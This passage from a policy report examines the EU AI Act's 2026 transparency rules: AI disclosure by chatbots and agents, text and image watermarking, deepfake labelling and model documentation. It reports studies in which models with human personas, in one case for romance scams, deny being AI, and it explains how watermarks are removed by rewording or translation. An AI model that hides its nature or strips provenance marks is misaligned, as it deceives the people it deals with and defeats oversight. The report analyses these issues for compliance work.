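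- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI";
- a purely technical description, such as "this system uses LLMs".

Many existing chat windows probably fail on the third point, since companies often give their bots a first name and call them assistants. In *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, likewise gives "I am a digital assistant" as an example of an inadequate notice.

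One prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to suffice in most cases. The Commission says reminders are likely to be needed where the risk is greater. Its examples include systems that deal with vulnerable people, AI companions, advice on money, law or health, and situations where someone needs to keep control of an agent's actions. AKOS goes further and generally recommends repeating the notice during use, especially for vulnerable groups. A provider that sells in several member states may therefore find that national authorities disagree on how often the notice should be repeated.

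The European Commission also expects the system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused about it. This is harder to build than a fixed notice at the start of every session. Ordinary software can display the notice, but the language model usually writes the answer to a question asked mid-conversation.

### What agents have to disclose

In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues found no guidance from the AI Office specifically on agents. Paragraph 31 of the July guidelines covers any agent that can interact with people while carrying out a task, such as booking a room or negotiating a contract. These agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". In *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya counts this specific guidance on agents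 among the changes from the May draft.

Providers often can't predict whom an agent will contact. When they can't, the European Commission wants them to build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instructions for every situation where contact with a person is reasonably likely. The agent should also identify itself to its user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result. This also applies when it relies on the output of other agents.

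The paragraph extends to agents that work through other agents. Suppose one firm's planning agent tells another firm's telephone agent to call a restaurant. Both providers might have to make the disclosure, but only the telephone agent speaks to the restaurant, so the planning agent would have to pass on its user's name with the task. The guidelines don't explain how the two providers should divide the work.

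Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. It doesn't mention the person behind the system, so the legal case for disclosing that person is weaker. The Commission sensibly refers to the need for transparency about who delegated the authority and who answers for the consequences, but a provider that disclosed only the AI would have a fair argument in court. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) makes a more modest case for disclosure, suggesting that sellers may want to know when a buyer is an AI agent so they can see whether agents cause more returns and disputed payments. It adds that harm to the seller may be better understood as a product liability issue.

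Naming the user can also be intrusive. Someone haggling over a second-hand sofa doesn't normally give a full name in the first message. "An AI agent acting for a private buyer" would be a reasonable disclosure until the parties agree to meet, but the guidelines don't address this.

An AI that imitates its own user is a harder case. *Who are you?* (2026) tested such "twins" on judges who were trying to detect them, and close friends could sometimes tell from small oddities in wording. The paper generally recommends disclosure but would allow undisclosed imitation in a few low-stakes situations. Article 50(1) has no such exception, so if a private user lets a twin answer friends' messages, the twin's provider must ensure that the friends know.

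### Four agents put to the test

**An agent that e-mails a supplier.** A manufacturer's purchasing agent e-mails a supplier to ask for a lower price. The agent meets all four elements because it sends the message itself, it can handle the reply, and a salesperson is likely to read the message. An ordinary e-mail doesn't make it obvious that the sender is an AI. The message needs a visible label, preferably at the top, and the manufacturer's name. A signature reading "Purchasing Assistant" is not enough. The supplier may have its own agent reading the inbox, but the purchasing agent can't determine that, so it should disclose by default.

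On platforms such as GitHub, outsiders propose changes to a project through pull requests, which the project's maintainers review. The exception for coding assistants covers developers who have chosen to use one, but not a maintainer who sees a pull request from an unfamiliar account and may discuss it with what looks like a colleague. If a coding agent submits the request and answers comments itself, it should identify itself as an AI. If a developer reviews the agent's code and submits it personally, the interaction is between two people.

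Many projects already have their own disclosure rules, though these bind contributors and not the providers of agents. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) describes projects that ask for the name of the tool, the extent of its help or a standard line in the commit message. One project distinguishes three levels of AI involvement. Another, the infrastructure tool Terraform, asks agents to declare themselves in the pull request title. A line at the end of a commit message is easier to overlook than a title, so it would be a weaker notice under Article 50(5).

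Hora and Robbes could not say whether contributors follow these rules, and other evidence suggests that many don't. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of twelve agents, in three snapshots up to April 2026. A substantial share of the activity came from "silent" and distributed agents that earlier surveys of files and pull requests had missed. *AgenTag* (2026) examined a dataset that labels pull requests as human or AI, and found that at least 5% of the "human" ones contained a disclosure of agent help that the labels had missed. *AgenTag* could also detect undisclosed AI authorship from the text of the request, with a score of 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is good enough for research, but a maintainer who relied on it would wrongly accuse some human contributors.

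A company whose staff send an AI support agent's drafts unread must still tell customers that they are dealing with an AI. According to the European Commission, the mere possibility that a human could step in doesn't remove this duty. AI-generated replies need a notice unless people have "properly reviewed" them and sent them as the customer's main contact. A worker who sends 200 replies an hour has 18 seconds for each, including the time to read the customer's question, and could hardly claim to have reviewed them all.

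It is less clear who is at fault. Article 50(1) binds the provider of the drafting tool, who may have designed it for careful review and can't see how the customer's staff use it. The employer, who sets the pace of work, is a deployer and has no duty under that provision. A cautious provider could attach a notice to every draft by default and let the worker remove it only after opening and approving the text. The guidelines don't require this design.

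A bot needs no notice if its output is meant only for other bots, but it can be hard to know that no person will receive it. *FEND* (2026) deals with telephone agents that try to work out whether a human or another AI has picked up. An agent that mistakes a person for a machine may talk over them or hang up, so the paper caps how often that mistake may happen and treats a detector that can't catch any AIs within the cap as unfit for use. It also rejects the idea that detection could replace disclosure. A caller's agent that identifies itself at the start of every call complies whether a person or a machine answers, and doing so adds only one unneeded sentence when a machine answers.

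### Whether systems admit to being an AI

There is little evidence on whether agents tell people by default that they are AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no documented default disclosure for 21 of 30 agents, and business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers. A contract can require the customer to display the notice, but the provider remains responsible under Article 50(1).

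The evidence is better on how models respond when someone asks whether they are an AI. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, began with a survey of 503 people in Britain, 62.6% of whom had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. It then showed 784 people from 49 countries the last turn of an imaginary conversation and asked what they would say next to find out. Only 31% of the resulting 3,152 queries were direct questions. Others were questions about whether the speaker was married, requests for a video call or attempts to trick the system, and 37% contained no explicit test.

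The researchers put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent. The role description contained no instruction about disclosure. The text models clearly admitted to being an AI in 8% to 92% of their answers, depending on the model, and the speech models in 10% to 57%. An evasive answer counted as a failure, as it should under the guidelines. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model, so a provider that tests its agent only with "Are you an AI?" will learn little about how it answers real customers.

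Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave 16 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) the persona of a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician, then asked indirect questions, such as how the speaker had acquired its knowledge. Some models described medical schooling and surgical training they never had. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied romance scams and gave three commercial models a human persona. It asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. The models did not admit to being an AI in any of the 300 answers.

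| Study and models | Instruction to the model | Answers admitting to being an AI |
|---|---|---|
| *RealityTest*, six of the best-scoring models | No role | 75–91% |
| | A role, such as customer service | 52–78% |
| | A role and "Never say you are AI" | 3–27% |
| Diep, 16 models | No persona | 99.8% |
| | Human professional persona | 36.2% |
| | Neurosurgeon, second experiment | 22.7% |
| | The same, with a general line on honesty | 26.2% |
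| | The same, with a line on answering honestly about its nature | 66.6% |
| *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, three models | Human persona for a romance scam | 0% |

The rates aren't comparable between studies because the questions and scoring differ. Within each study, though, the instructions make a very large difference. The models evidently can disclose that they are AIs, but one sentence in the instructions is enough to stop most of them.

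Responsibility for disclosure falls on the provider of the AI system, because Article 50 applies to systems and not to general-purpose models as such. The European Commission only encourages model makers to build in disclosure. A provider that writes "never say you are AI" into a customer service agent has designed it to fail at disclosure, and better techniques would not fix that. A provider that lets its customers add such a line through a settings page also takes a risk, and would do better to lock the setting.

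Existing techniques only partly work for a provider that does want honest answers. Diep's extra line roughly tripled the disclosure rate but still left a third of the answers without an admission. The provider could add a separate filter that recognises questions about identity and replies with a fixed sentence. The questions in *RealityTest* are too varied for such a filter to rely on a short list of phrases, though the dataset could help to train a better one. Since most people in that study didn't ask directly, honest answers can't replace a notice at the start.

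All three studies first appeared before the duty applied, and newer models have come out since. They tested how models behaved and did not measure how many companies broke the law. No one appears to have tested deployed services since 2 August 2026. The closest study is *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), which examined the model-sharing platform Hugging Face up to 3 September. Of 1,394 descriptions that mentioned the Act, 1,128 had short statements on compliance and responsibility, which cover who must comply but not how. The study did not look at notices to users. An authority could fill the gap with little effort by asking the questions from *RealityTest* in a few hundred chat windows.

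### Do people still read the notices?

The objection to more notices is that if every chat window, phone call and e-mail carries one, people will stop reading them, including the few that matter, much as they click away cookie banners. The Commission itself warns of "banner blindness" and wants notices to be proportionate to the context.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed policy issues with a persuasive chatbot. Of the 494 participants shown an AI label beforehand, 97.8% later said they had seen it. Some may have been guessing, because 29.5% of the participants without a label also claimed to have seen one. But even if those who overlooked the label guessed at that same rate, about 97% must have noticed it. They learned little from it, because 98% of the group without a label also knew they had been talking to an AI. A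 different notice, which disclosed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, did reduce the chatbot's influence.

The experiment can't settle whether people get used to such notices, since each participant saw the notice once and had agreed to take part in a study. It does suggest that an AI label adds little where people already know they are dealing with an AI, and that the strict reading of the obviousness exception will produce many such labels. However, most British respondents to *RealityTest* had been unsure at least once whether they were dealing with an AI, mainly with customer service, so a notice at the start of a support call is worth the few seconds it takes. The case for repeating it every few minutes is much weaker outside the riskier settings, and AKOS's general recommendation to repeat could make the problem worse.

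### Credentials for agents

A plain-language notice is easy to fake or leave out, and it doesn't prove whom an agent represents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer, with cryptography to confirm where the agent came from. The European Commission now lists verifiable credentials as one way for agents to disclose their identity "to the extent feasible". It cites the EU Digital Identity Wallets and the proposed European Business Wallets, which can store electronic attestations of an agent's identity and authority.

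In the supplier case, a trusted body could issue a signed statement that the purchasing agent belongs to the manufacturer and may place orders of up to €5,000. The agent would send the statement with its first e-mail. The supplier's software would check the signature, confirm that the issuer hasn't withdrawn the statement, and show the salesperson a line saying that an AI is writing on the manufacturer's behalf. The last step is necessary because a credential that only machines can read would not satisfy Article 50(1). For private users, a credential could in principle confirm that the agent acts for a real, identified person without revealing that person's name to the other side.

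Only 7 of the 30 agents in the *2025 AI Agent Index* published stable technical identifiers that a website could check, which are a basic form of credential. Credentials would be most useful between businesses, where a supplier wants to know whether a customer's agent is authorised to order before shipping anything. They would help less against fraud, because a scammer's agent would not present one, and the supplier can't conclude much from a missing credential until most legitimate agents carry them.

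## Marking and labelling AI-generated content

Article 50 gives providers and deployers different duties for AI-generated content. Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates or manipulates audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Under Article 50(4), a deployer must tell people that a deepfake is artificial, and do the same for AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The deployer's label must be visible or audible without any tool. As the European Commission points out in its July guidelines, the deployer therefore can't rely on the provider's mark, which may be invisible because it is read by software.

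In the recruitment case, the software firm must mark the letters and chat answers its agent writes, as well as give the required notice at the start of the conversation. The employer doesn't have to label the letters, because it sends them to individual applicants and doesn't publish them. If it put a realistic AI-generated video of its chief executive on its careers page, it would have to label the video.

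### Which output needs a mark

The marking duty covers agents and general-purpose assistants as well as single-purpose generators. It also applies to text that a person and an AI system wrote together. The Act exempts only standard editing, output that doesn't substantially alter the user's input, and some uses in law enforcement. The European Commission excludes considerably more, reasoning that the duty exists to protect people from deception.

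| Output | Does it need a mark? |
|---|---|
| Letter, e-mail or chat answer written by an agent | Yes |
| Summary or paraphrase of an existing text | Yes |
| Correction of spelling and grammar, light polishing | No |
| Translation | No |
| Source code, including its comments | No |
| Single words, captions, short sequences of numbers | No |
| An agent's intermediate reasoning, web requests and browser actions | No |
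| Messages between agents that no person sees | No |
| Strictly technical output kept inside a company | No, if safeguards prevent it from leaving |

The recruitment agent's scores therefore don't need a mark, but its CV summaries do, even if only the recruiter reads them. The exception for internal documents is unlikely to apply, because a CV summary is hardly "strictly technical". The scope of the exclusion for reasoning is also unclear. Many assistants show users a summary of their reasoning, and the guidelines don't address whether that summary is an intermediate step or ordinary generated text.

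Editing no longer counts as standard when it materially changes the meaning, style or intent of a text. This leaves many edits between correcting a paragraph and rewriting it hard to classify. Translation is exempt, which is surprising because a translator chooses almost every word.

### The four required qualities

Article 50(2) requires the provider's technical solution to have four qualities, which the European Commission defines roughly as follows:

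- Effective: the solution can detect its own marks and lets people tell the system's output from other content.
- Reliable: it identifies the output accurately under normal conditions.
- Robust: it still does so after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- Interoperable: it works across different providers' systems, whichever marking technique each of them uses.

A mark must come with a detector that gives results a person can understand, and people who may encounter the content must have access to the detector.

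The four qualities apply only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Feasibility is an objective test, so a small firm isn't excused because it lacks engineers. But no provider has to use a technique that doesn't exist yet or works only in a laboratory. Providers have to update their marks and detectors as the state of the art changes.

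### The code of practice

Independent experts drafted the code of practice on AI-generated content, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. The Commission assessed the code as adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, *Watermarking*, 2026). Authorities will therefore mainly check whether signatories follow the code. The Commission expects providers that have not signed to compare their own measures with those in the code.

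About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). By September, its list had 95 signatories for Section 1, on marking and detection, and 192 for Section 2, on labelling. Some organisations signed both. The Section 1 signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Ashby, which makes recruitment software. Midjourney and xAI, which offer image generators, were not on the list.

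No single technique has all four qualities, so the code requires at least two layers of marking for most content, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). The first is metadata, a record attached to the file, which the provider signs digitally so that tampering can be detected. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA, an industry standard for such records, the only technology that fits the description. The second is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, which can remain when someone strips the metadata. Providers may add logs or fingerprints of their output, but these can't replace the two layers.

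Text in a chat window can't carry metadata, so the watermark alone is sufficient there. Delbianco and colleagues report that signatories must watermark texts longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. A software firm that had signed would not have to watermark a three-sentence rejection e-mail, which is well below that length.

Providers must normally offer detection free of charge. At present, someone checking an image has to try each provider's detector, and signatories have until 2 February 2027 to implement a common way of finding the right one. For plain text, the code lets providers restrict detectors to verified experts, because results for short passages can mislead. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which require that people exposed to the content be able to check it. The code's adequacy assessment gives a signatory a good defence, but a court could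 still read Article 50(2) more strictly.

### How a text watermark works

According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), Google has used a watermark called SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic bases the watermark for its Claude models on the same approach. The method changes how the software picks each token, without adding anything to the text.

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. With a simple version of the watermark, the software does the following instead:

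1. It combines a secret key with the previous four tokens, and uses the result to give each possible next token a value of 0 or 1.
2. It draws two candidates according to the model's ordinary probabilities. Both can be the same token.
3. It holds a "tournament", in which a candidate with value 1 beats a candidate with value 0. If the values are equal, it picks one of the two at random.
4. It writes the winner and starts again. The previous four tokens are now different, so the values are too.

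Suppose the recruitment agent has written "We regret that we cannot offer you the", and the model gives "position" a probability of 50%, "job" 30% and "role" 20%. The key gives "job" the value 1 and the other two 0. "Job" is then chosen whenever at least one of the two draws produces it, so its probability rises to 1 − 0.7² = 51%, while "position" falls to 35% and "role" to 14%. In another sentence, the key might favour "role". Averaged over all possible keys, each word keeps its original probability, so a reader would not notice the watermark.

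The strength of the signal depends on how much choice the model had. Delbianco and colleagues give the probability that the chosen token has the value 1, averaged over keys, as

1/2 + (1 − C)/4

where C is the probability that two draws produce the same token. In the example, C = 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so the probability is 65.5%. In unmarked text it is 50%.

The detector needs the key, but not the prompt. It recomputes the value of every token, counts the ones, and compares the count with what chance would produce:

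score = (number of ones − n/2) / √(n/4)

Here n is the number of tokens that have four others before them. A 200-token letter has 196 of these, so an unmarked letter should contain about 98 ones, with a standard deviation of 7. Most tokens offer less choice than the one in the example. If the average probability of a one is 59.5%, a marked letter should contain about 117 ones, for a score of (117 − 98)/7 = 2.7. Only about 1% of unmarked texts score above 2.33. A detector with that threshold would report a mark in this letter, but it would miss more than a third of marked letters this long because their scores would fall below 2.33.

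Editing weakens the signal quickly, because changing one token corrupts its own value and those of the next four. If someone replaces one token in ten at random, only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the values remain intact and the expected score drops to 1.6. An 800-token text with the same share of changes would still score about 3.2. SynthID-Text itself runs several rounds for each token, with new values in each, which strengthens the signal, but not in proportion to the number of rounds.

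Predictable text carries very little signal. After "for i in" in Python code, a model might give "range" a probability of 98%. Both candidates will then almost always be "range", so the key can't affect the choice. If a single alternative has the other 2%, the formula gives a 51% probability of a 1, barely above chance. This lean towards 1 is about a sixteenth of the lean in the letter. The text length needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the lean, so a program made entirely of such tokens would have to be about 250 times as long as the letter would.

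### What the watermark does to quality, and how often a detector finds it

Nemecek and colleagues couldn't test Claude or Gemini because nobody outside the companies can switch off their watermarks, so they ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, using 500 general questions and 364 programming problems. For each one, they compared a watermarked answer with an unwatermarked one. They also compared two unwatermarked answers generated from different random seeds to measure how much answers differ by chance.

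| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity (how surprising another model finds the prose) | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Share of comparisons won by marked prose, judged by a model | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Programs that passed their tests, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that passed their tests, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
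| Separation of marked from unmarked prose (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Separation of marked from unmarked code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The watermark made no more difference to prose than a new random seed did. It lowered Llama's score on code by about three percentage points and had no measurable effect on Gemma's. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

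Detection was much weaker. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector missed 61% of marked passages at 200 tokens, the length at which the code of practice starts to require a watermark. These figures come from a simple detector that averages the values. Google's open-source release also includes a trained detector, which might do better.

Nemecek and colleagues treat the poor result on code as a gap in providers' compliance with Article 50, but the Commission reads the article as not requiring a mark on source code. The same weakness matters for predictable prose that the duty covers, such as short factual answers and form letters, including rejection letters.

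### What providers have done

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the duty applied. They asked each one for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, then looked for marks in the files and documentation. They found machine-readable marking in 19 systems (38%), five of which marked only some of their images. Marking was most common among companies that ran their own models, where eight out of ten marked their output. Apps built on other companies' models often lacked the mark even when the model maker offered one.

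At the time, twelve systems used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark. Only Gemini used both of the code's layers, and its metadata did not follow the signed C2PA standard. The audit could have missed some watermarks because it could search only for those with a public detector.

The study's figure for labelling deepfakes, 8%, is harder to interpret because it describes the tools' default settings. Nine systems put a visible sign on their images, but five of them let users avoid it, for example by paying, so the study counted only the other four as adequate. But Article 50(4) binds whoever deploys the system, and a company can add its own label before it publishes a picture. The 8% therefore doesn't measure how often deployers fail to label.

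For text, the largest change came in August 2026. Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August onwards carry a text watermark, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Users can't turn it off, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the marking applies worldwide.

Many users objected to the mark. Nemecek and colleagues describe online discussions with thousands of participants, reports of cancelled subscriptions, and a supposed removal tool that gained more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Some users called the mark useless because anyone could remove it, while others complained that nobody could escape it. Both groups exaggerated, since a mark made with the published method survives light editing but not a thorough rewrite.

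404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* accused AI companies of treating words as interchangeable. The tests on open models can't fully refute that, because neither perplexity nor a model's preference is a good measure of style. Some users also feared that the watermark identifies them. The published method carries no information about the user, and Anthropic denies that its version does. But a company that gave each customer a separate key could trace a text by checking which key matched, and outsiders could not tell whether a company did this. Nemecek and colleagues therefore call for independent audits of how companies manage their keys. They also want companies to release matched outputs with and without the watermark, which would be easy to produce.

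Few people can check a text for a mark. Anthropic makes its detector available to eligible organisations and selected enterprises, but not to the general public. In September, Nemecek and colleagues wrote that no public tool could test the deployed text watermarks. Images are easier to check because anyone can inspect their C2PA metadata with a public verification tool, unless someone has removed it.

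The transition period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, and it is too early to say how many providers met the deadline. The provider to watch is OpenAI, which said in 2024 that it had built a text watermark but not released it. It was concerned that even a low error rate would wrongly flag many people, and that the watermark would burden non-native speakers who rely on AI for help with writing. In August, Axios described OpenAI's marking as centred on images and audio. OpenAI has nevertheless signed Section 1, which calls for a watermark in longer texts. Without a detector, outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT's text now carries one.

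### What deployers have to label

The Act defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video that an AI system has made or altered, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that people are likely to mistake for genuine. The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist. On that reading, a photorealistic AI-generated picture of an invented team on an employer's careers page would probably count as a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. The broad reading fits the aim of preventing deception, but it stretches the word "existing", and a company fined over a picture of an invented person could reasonably challenge that interpretation.

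The labelling duty depends on how the content would appear to the audience the deployer can foresee, including any children or elderly people, and can apply even if the deployer didn't intend to deceive anyone. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them, such as a line in the end credits. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons is not a deployer and has no labelling duty under the Act, although other laws may prohibit the content.

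The duty for text is narrower, applying only to published text that informs the public on matters such as politics, health, the environment or consumer safety. It covers a listed company's report to investors, but normally not an advertisement or a news summary that a chatbot gives to one user.

A publisher does not have to label such text if two conditions are met. First, someone with relevant knowledge must have reviewed the substance, including at least checking the facts, or an editor must have exercised real control over it. A spell-check or quick approval is not enough. Second, a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility, and the European Commission expects the publisher to make that party's identity and contact details easy to find. The exception no longer applies if an AI system substantively changes the text after the editor has approved it.

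The code of practice offers signatories a free EU icon based on the letters "AI", which is sufficient as a label on its own. According to DLA Piper, the icon belongs where people will notice it without searching, such as the top corner of an image or near a headline. Audio needs a spoken notice at the start, and long videos should repeat the label. Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that the code also encourages providers to build in an optional labelling button. This would help small deployers, who may not know about the labelling duty.

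### The argument that nobody can mark text robustly

Two mathematical results discussed by Delbianco and colleagues suggest that providers of text generators can't meet the marking duty at all. In the first, Zhang and colleagues proved that an attacker who can judge the quality of a text and generate small rewrites can remove any watermark without lowering that quality. The attacker changes a phrase, keeps the change if the text is still good, and repeats this until the watermark is gone.

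The second result, by Sadasivan and colleagues, limits how well any detector can perform. If d measures how far the distribution of machine text differs from that of human text, on a scale from 0 to 1, a detector's separation score can't exceed 1/2 + d − d²/2. For d = 0.1, the maximum is 0.595, while tossing a coin scores 0.5. A watermark increases d, but editing reduces it again. Article 50(2) requires robustness, which the Commission defines to include robustness against deliberate attacks, so on this argument no provider can comply.

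The reply is that the Act requires robustness only as far as feasible. Delbianco and colleagues also point out that Zhang's theorem rules out a guarantee against every attacker, but that watermarks can still be useful. This reply is legally correct, but in practice removing a mark takes little skill. Asking a second model to reword the text greatly weakens the signal, and translation can destroy it. Text watermarks will therefore reveal AI use far more often when people don't think to hide it than when they do.

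The state of the art sets a minimum for marking, so limits on feasibility do not excuse every weakness. Otherwise, a provider could do almost nothing and still comply. An open-source text watermark exists and two large companies use one, so a provider that generates long texts without any mark will find it hard to argue that marking is infeasible. Above that minimum, neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how often a detector must succeed.

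To fill this gap, Delbianco and colleagues propose publishing a certificate for each watermark that states how often the detector errs for texts of a given length, language, predictability and amount of editing. The detector would return "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive", with separate limits on its false-positive and false-negative rates. They tested the idea in a simulation with a single tournament round. With one token in ten replaced, the detector returned "supported" for 24% of marked texts at 200 tokens and "inconclusive" for two-thirds. At 3,200 tokens, it returned "supported" for 90%.

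The simulation used artificial word probabilities and random substitutions, so its results provide little evidence about Claude or Gemini. It does show a risk for providers that calibrate a detector only on unedited text. Such a detector wrongly returned "not supported" for 80% or more of marked texts once 15% of their tokens had changed. The paper acknowledges a weakness in its proposal. Under the code, an unreliable detector justifies restricted access, so a provider that prefers to keep its detector private has less reason to improve it.

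### A marked e-mail and an unlabelled article

If an applicant writes a 300-token e-mail and asks Claude to correct the mistakes, the Act requires no mark because this is standard editing. According to Axios, text that Claude has only proofread may still show one. DesignRush, a trade news site, reports Anthropic's response that Claude normally chooses too few of the words itself when proofreading to leave a mark.

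The simple tournament described above supports Anthropic's position here. When the model copies a correct sentence, each next token is almost certain and carries no signal. If only 20 tokens involve as much choice as picking between "position", "job" and "role", the expected score is about 0.4, and the e-mail has roughly a 2.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, compared with 1% for unmarked text. If the applicant instead asks Claude to make the e-mail sound more professional, the model chooses many more words. This makes the mark stronger, but the new style may go beyond standard editing, in which case the Act requires a mark.

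Translation is the main problem. If the applicant writes the e-mail in Polish and has Claude translate it, the Act still doesn't require a mark, even though Claude chose nearly every English word. If the provider marks the translation anyway, a detector could find a strong mark in a letter whose content is entirely the applicant's own. The impossibility argument doesn't help with this case, because it concerns marks that disappear. The reply doesn't help either, because Article 50(2) doesn't stop a provider from marking more than it has to.

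The harm comes from treating a mark as proof of authorship. Android Authority quotes Anthropic as saying that the key can be used to answer only one question: "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?" An employer that rejected applicants for a positive result would be misusing the detector. Restricting access to the detector makes such misuse less likely but leaves a wrongly accused applicant without a way to check the result.

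Suppose a local newspaper has a language model draft an 800-token report on a council decision. An editor checks the facts against the minutes and changes one word in ten. The newspaper takes editorial responsibility and names a contact on its website. The article then needs no label, even though the model wrote most of it. The model's provider still had to mark the draft, and a detector would probably still find the mark after the edits, though readers can't see it.

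A perfect watermark would not change what those readers learn, because the Act accepts a responsible editor in place of a label. The newspaper's compliance therefore depends on whether it really reviewed the article, not on impossibility results about marking. Records of the editor's corrections would be good evidence of that review.

Robustness matters more when a website publishes AI-written political articles without review or a label. A market surveillance authority with access to the detector could find the marks and ask for the site's editorial records. The marks alone would not prove a breach, since they don't show whether anyone reviewed the articles. If the operator had first rewritten the articles with a second model that adds no watermark, the authority might have found no marks and had no reason to ask for the records.

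## Documentation of models and of the systems built on them

Beyond notices and marks that disclose the use of AI, the right people should get documentation of how a company built the AI, what it tested and how often the AI fails. In the recruitment case, the model maker writes for the AI Office and the software firm, and the software firm writes for the authorities and the employer. The model maker's duties under Article 53 already apply to new models, and the software firm's duties under Articles 11 and 13 start in December 2027.

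### What the model maker has to write

| Document | Reader | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Architecture, size, training method, origin and selection of data, computing power, energy use, evaluation results |
| Information for downstream providers (Annex XII) | Firms that build on the model | Intended tasks, permitted uses, size, input limits, integration, type and origin of data |
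| Summary of training content | Everyone | Main data sources, handling of copyright opt-outs and illegal content |
| Safety and security framework and model reports (2025 code, systemic risk only) | AI Office | Risk thresholds, evaluations, safeguards, reasons for considering the risks acceptable |

Annex XII leaves out the training compute, the energy use and, most importantly for the software firm, the evaluation results. But the annex is only a minimum. Article 53 also requires model makers to give firms information that provides a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and helps them meet their own obligations. For a recruitment agent, that arguably includes evaluation results. The same provision protects trade secrets, however, and nobody has settled how much a model maker may withhold to protect them.

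The transparency chapter of the 2025 code includes a documentation form that shows who should receive each item. Signatories also promise to answer justified requests from downstream providers within 14 days. A software firm that gets no useful answer can complain to the AI Office. The office has opened a reporting channel for such firms, and it sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

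If the firm builds on an open-source model without systemic risk, the model maker doesn't have to provide the Annex XI file or the Annex XII information. The firm can then run any test it likes on the model but may have little documentation on it.

Even a model maker that wants to comply may lack some of the required information. Annex XI requires it to document where the training data came from, but a maker that started from another company's model may know only some of the sources. A maker also cannot test every use its customers will think of. It could submit a complete file that does not mention hiring because it never tested the model on ranking CVs.

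The safety reports don't fill that gap. Signatories of the code's safety chapter always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also state who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities that signatories must allocate in their framework: oversight; ownership; support and monitoring; and assurance. Allocating these helps the AI Office find the right person to question, but a software firm can't learn from it whether the model favours applicants with certain names. The public sees a summary of the safety reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

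### Audits of the training-content summaries

Outsiders can check only the summary of training content, since the other documents are confidential or go to customers. Article 53(1)(d) requires this summary to be "sufficiently detailed" and to follow a template from the AI Office. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". It covers public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that providers must publish the summary by the time the model is released in the EU, both on their website and wherever they distribute the model publicly.

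Large providers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of training data in the documentation for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both released after the duty began. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The search found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

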